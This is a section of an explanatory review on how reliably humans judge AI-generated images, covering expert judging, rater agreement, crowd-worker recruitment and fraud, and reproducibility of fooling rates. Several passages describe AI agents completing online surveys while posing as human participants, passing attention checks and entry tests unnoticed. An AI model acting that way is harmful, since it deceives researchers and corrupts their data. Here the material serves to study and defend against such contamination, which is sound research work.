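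People who can explain a flaw in a generated image may still fail to spot it. In *When expertise fails*, 31 dermatologists looked at four pictures of vitiligo, a skin condition, one of which was generated. Junior doctors picked it out more often than senior ones. Once they knew the answer, the senior doctors could name what was biologically wrong with it, while the juniors had mostly relied on a general impression. The test used only one generated picture, so a repeat could easily rank the two groups differently, but the experiment suggests asking experts for a blind verdict before asking them for reasons.

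Blind judging is even more important when the experts built the generator, because they have a stake in the result and may overlook flaws they have grown used to or would rather not report. Mixing in real photographs, without saying how many, reveals experts who see flaws everywhere but not those who would rather not find any, so the team also needs some judges who gain nothing from a good score.

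Expert knowledge can also go out of date. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* reports that 32 gastroenterologists recognised almost every image from CycleGAN, an older generator, but only 22.7% of those from a diffusion model. Their years of experience made little difference.

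## Whether a second team would get the same answer

A fooling rate is of little use to other developers if a second team, with its own judges, would get a different one. To check, the second team needs to know how the first ran its test, and papers often leave that out. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 papers on generators that make pictures from written descriptions. Seventeen used only automatic scores. The other 20 had people evaluate the pictures, but most gave few details about how the evaluation was done.

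| Detail | Papers that report it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Number of pictures | 18 |
| Number of raters | 11 |
| Instructions to raters | 5 |
| Ratings per picture | 4 |
| Pay | 3 |
| Requirements for taking part | 2 |
| Agreement between raters | 0 |

Otani and colleagues then designed a standard protocol and tried it on Mechanical Turk. Workers scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how well it matched its description and on fidelity, meaning how much it looked like a real photograph. They did not judge whether it was real or generated, so the scores can't be converted into fooling rates. The lessons about wording, recruitment and sample size should still apply to real-or-generated tests, though, because those tests depend on the same choices.

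### Wording and recruitment

The team measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and ratings unrelated to each other give 0. When workers rated "quality" on an ordinary five-point scale, alpha was 0.18. When the question asked instead whether the picture looked AI-generated or real, with a specific label for each point, alpha rose to 0.39.

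Recruitment mattered even more. The team posted the same task under four different entry requirements on a single day. The task contained 100 photographs and 100 Stable Diffusion images.

| Who could take part | Alpha, fidelity | Stable Diffusion | Photographs | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with over 5,000 tasks and 99% approval | 0.11 | 3.81 | 4.78 | 12 |
| The same, in English-speaking countries only | 0.39 | 2.83 | 4.43 | 16 |
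| The same, after a short skills test | 0.37 | 2.71 | 4.32 | 20 |
| "Masters", a status Amazon gave to good workers | 0.53 | 2.65 | 4.58 | 25 |

Stable Diffusion's score fell by 1.16 points from the first row to the last, although the pictures were the same. In the main experiment, the best and worst of four generators differed by only 1.32 points. Two teams with different entry requirements for workers could therefore score the same generator almost as far apart as one team would score a good generator and a bad one. Each group may have had as few as 15 workers, so the small differences among the last three rows could be chance.

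Careful judges can still disagree. People who can't tell generated pictures from photographs have to guess, and their guesses agree only by chance. In a real-or-generated test, alpha will therefore fall as generators improve. A team that wants to check whether its judges are careful should measure their agreement on obvious fakes.

### How many descriptions and raters

In the main experiment, 148 workers gave 15,000 ratings to photographs and to pictures that four generators made from 1,000 captions. Otani and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples of captions and recalculated the scores. They conclude in one part of the paper that a stable ranking takes more than 100 captions, and in another that it takes more than 500.

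Their published effect sizes suggest that both figures can be right. If the average scores of two generators differ by g standard deviations, the chance that a sample of n captions puts them in the wrong order is about

$$\Phi\left(-g\sqrt{n/2}\right)$$

About 100 captions were enough to rank these generators by realism, but ranking them by how well their images matched the captions took several hundred. The two generators closest in realism differed by 0.39 standard deviations and would swap places in 11% of samples of 20 captions, but in only 0.3% of samples of 100. The two closest in matching the captions differed by 0.18 standard deviations and would swap places in 10% of samples of 100 captions and 0.2% of samples of 500.

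To study how the number of raters affects the result, the team collected 60 ratings for each of 13 photographs and 13 Stable Diffusion pictures, then drew smaller samples of those ratings. With few ratings per picture, the generated pictures sometimes seemed to match their captions better than the photographs did. The test overstates this problem for ordinary pictures, because the team had picked captions on which raters disagreed in a pilot.

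Otani and colleagues also provide a reporting template. It covers the number of captions, raters and ratings per item, the generators, the criteria and type of rating, the platform, entry requirements, pay, interface, instructions and agreement between raters. A real-or-generated test would need to add the exposure time, the share of real pictures and whether judges know it, any feedback, and how the team selected the images.

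### Careless, fraudulent and practised workers

Estimates of bad data differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports on a test for automated agents, programs that complete a study without a person, among 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. The test flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Most of the flagged answers looked like they came from old-fashioned scripts, not language models. But *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people who were distracted or had help from a chatbot.

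Commercial interests make the low estimate harder to trust. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded that research and built the detector, which outside researchers can't examine. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. That is a good result, but the trial covered only five kinds of agent. Companies can also benefit from high estimates. CloudResearch, which sells detection tools, reports that 18% to 32% of respondents on three unnamed platforms were problematic or fraudulent.

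Many supposed bots are people. The psychologist Leib Litman found that they were typically workers abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. This would explain why agreement rose so much when Otani's team admitted only workers in English-speaking countries, although a worker can fake a location. Honest participants' attention also varies by platform. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, people on Prolific and CloudResearch passed attention checks more often than Mechanical Turk workers or students did.

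If 16% of judges click at random and the rest are right 85% of the time, average accuracy falls to 79%. If the attentive judges are only guessing, random clicking doesn't change the average. Two teams with crowds of different quality will therefore disagree most about generators whose images are easy to spot.

Conscientious workers can cause a different problem, because they get better with practice. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) asked Mechanical Turk workers about 50,000 questions on real and generated faces, including whether a face was real. Three workers answered each question, and only 59 took part, so each gave about 2,500 answers on average. By the end, they had far more experience than a HYPE judge, who sees about a hundred pictures and never returns. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* reports little improvement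 among Pavão's repeat visitors, but they had seen only a few dozen images. A team can limit the answers per worker, as Otani's team did, but it can't easily tell who has practised in other teams' tests.

### Chatbots in the worker's place

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for 33% to 46% of their summaries of medical abstracts. Clicking "real" or "generated" is much less work than writing a summary, so workers have less reason to get help, but a click leaves no text to analyse. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that published estimates of AI assistance run from 0% to 35%, and that none comes from direct observation. In its own studies of Prolific workers, a few people accounted for most of the assistance.

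A program can also replace the worker entirely. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that answered whole surveys and passed 99.8% of attention checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks identities, devices and past behaviour. They add that nobody can check the result because Westwood withheld the code. One of the five people who wrote the reply works for Prolific, and another has advised it.

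The evidence for agents in visual experiments is similar. A group of psychologists suggested that odd response times in their Prolific data came from bots. A critic replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual times don't imply bots, and the psychologists conceded the point. But in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they showed videos of bots, built by prompting alone, completing three typical online tasks.

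### Could a vision model take the test unnoticed?

Some models can now tell real images from generated ones well enough to pass as human participants. In *ThinkFake* (2025), general-purpose models such as ChatGPT-4o and o3 failed at this task. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly classified 92.8% of the portraits in the test by Kim and colleagues. People in their twenties averaged 88.5%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the model's score would not stand out among theirs. Some other models would be easier to notice, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which answered "AI" for 87% of the portraits.

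Operating the test is harder. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive models on ten psychology experiments in a web browser. Only 167 of 400 sessions passed every check for completion, and the rest failed mostly because the agents declared themselves finished too early. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a single run of each experiment. None of the ten tasks used generated images. In the most similar one, agents had to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones, and they beat chance in 90% of the sessions with enough data. However, the agents took up to ten times as long as people to respond, and the researchers had switched off the deadlines.

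These experiments show the two abilities separately. None of them put a vision model into a real-or-generated test on a recruitment platform to see whether anyone noticed. The danger is plausible but unmeasured. Showing each image for one second and setting a short deadline for answers would probably stop agents as slow as these.

A single undetected model among the judges could affect the result of a small test. If 29 judges guess at random and the thirtieth, a model, is right 92.8% of the time, average accuracy rises by 1.4 percentage points, slightly more than the standard error for StyleGAN's small faces in HYPE. Publishing each judge's score would expose such an outlier.

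### Screens, timing and compression

A second team's judges will also use different screens. A typical screen redraws 60 times a second, so it can show a picture only for a multiple of 16.7 milliseconds. If the browser is late by one redraw, an exposure of 100 milliseconds is off by 17%, while an exposure of one second is off by less than 2%. HYPE-time changes exposures in steps of 10 milliseconds, so some steps make no difference on such a screen. Its 30-millisecond masks last either 17 or 33 milliseconds.

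Screen size affects how much detail judges can see. Kim and colleagues showed portraits up to 450 pixels wide, but only 350 on narrow screens, about 60% of the area. This may partly explain why phone users scored lower. In *Look here! A parametric learning based approach to redirect visual attention* (2020), Mejjati, Gomez and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers whether someone had edited each photograph, and excluded anyone with a screen smaller than 1,000 by 600 pixels. That rule makes viewing conditions more alike, but it would rule out most phone users, who made up four-fifths of Kim's participants.

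Compression can hide the flaws in generated images. In the laboratory test by Li and colleagues, people recognised only half as many fakes after the pictures had been through social media. A team that tests the original files will therefore get a different answer from one that tests copies from social media. Within a test, real and generated images need the same size, file format and compression, or judges may learn to recognise the processing instead of the generator's output.

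### What each safeguard catches

Safeguards against careless judges vary greatly in strictness. The last column is the chance that someone who answers at random gets through.

| Test | Rule | Random guessers who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern web test | Recognise one obvious fake | 50% |
| Mejjati and colleagues | Call none of five obvious edits "definitely not edited" | 24% |
| Goetschalckx and colleagues | Catch 13 of 20 crude fakes | 13% |
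| Maluleke and colleagues | Get 8 of 10 hidden questions right and repeat 8 of 10 answers | 0.3% |
| HYPE's entry test | Get 33 of 50 right on both real and generated pictures | 0.03% |

HYPE's entry test keeps out guessers best, but it also changes the population of raters most, because it excludes attentive people who are bad at spotting fakes. Claude Fable 5's scores on Kim's portraits would be high enough to pass the test.

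Obviously fake control images exclude few attentive people, so the remaining judges still resemble the original crowd. But these images don't catch a worker who calls everything generated, so a team also needs some unmistakable photographs. Repeated questions catch random clicking, but not a worker who always gives the same answer.

A minimum viewing time removes people who rush, but also people who are quick and accurate. Mejjati and colleagues discarded workers who averaged under two seconds per image. Stein's paid judges averaged one to two seconds, so the same rule would have removed many of them and might have raised the average accuracy.

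Paying workers for correct answers makes them try harder without excluding anyone, so the score describes motivated viewers rather than people scrolling past a picture. The payment also gives workers a reason to consult a vision model.

None of these measures controls for judges' backgrounds. When Maluleke and colleagues showed workers pairs of real photographs, one of a Black person and one of a white person, the workers preferred the one of the white person 55.2% of the time. The cause may be the workers' preferences or a difference in photo quality. The researchers didn't record who the workers were, so a second team could not recruit a similar group.

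### Resampling is not repeating

HYPE supported its claim of reliability by bootstrapping its original judges, and Otani and colleagues bootstrapped captions and ratings. Resampling shows how much a score depends on which judges or pictures were sampled. It can't show the effect of a new platform, new instructions or a different year, because all the resampled data were collected under the same conditions.

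Even if nothing changes except the judges, a repeat will vary more than many readers expect. HYPE's score for StyleGAN's large faces had a 95% interval of ±4.7 points. A second group of 30 judges has its own sampling error, so its score would land inside that interval only about 83% of the time. In general, 95% of repeats should fall within

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{2\,(SE^2 + \tau^2)}$$

of the first result, where τ is the standard deviation of whatever differs between teams. With a standard error of 2.4 and no team differences, the range is ±6.7 points. If τ were 3 points (an invented figure), it would be almost ±11. Only a repeat by new people can reveal τ.

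Otani's team partly repeated its own test with two more sets of descriptions. The four generators finished in the same order for fidelity all three times, and no score moved by more than 0.22 points. The order for matching the description did change, with GLIDE moving from last place to second. Because the platform and interface stayed the same, these repeats show that the fidelity ranking holds for new descriptions, but not that another team would reproduce it.

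The colour test comes closer to a true replication, because Guadarrama and colleagues retested two of the programs from Zhang's experiment. Each program's score differed by only about 1.3 standard errors between the two experiments, but the results are too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points between teams.

Researchers can no longer repeat most of the older tests exactly, because Mechanical Turk has closed. Otani's team got its best agreement from workers with "Masters" status, which existed only there. A team that runs HYPE or Otani's protocol today has to recruit elsewhere. If its scores differ from the published ones, it can't tell whether the crowd or the procedure is responsible unless it retests some of the original generators alongside the new ones.
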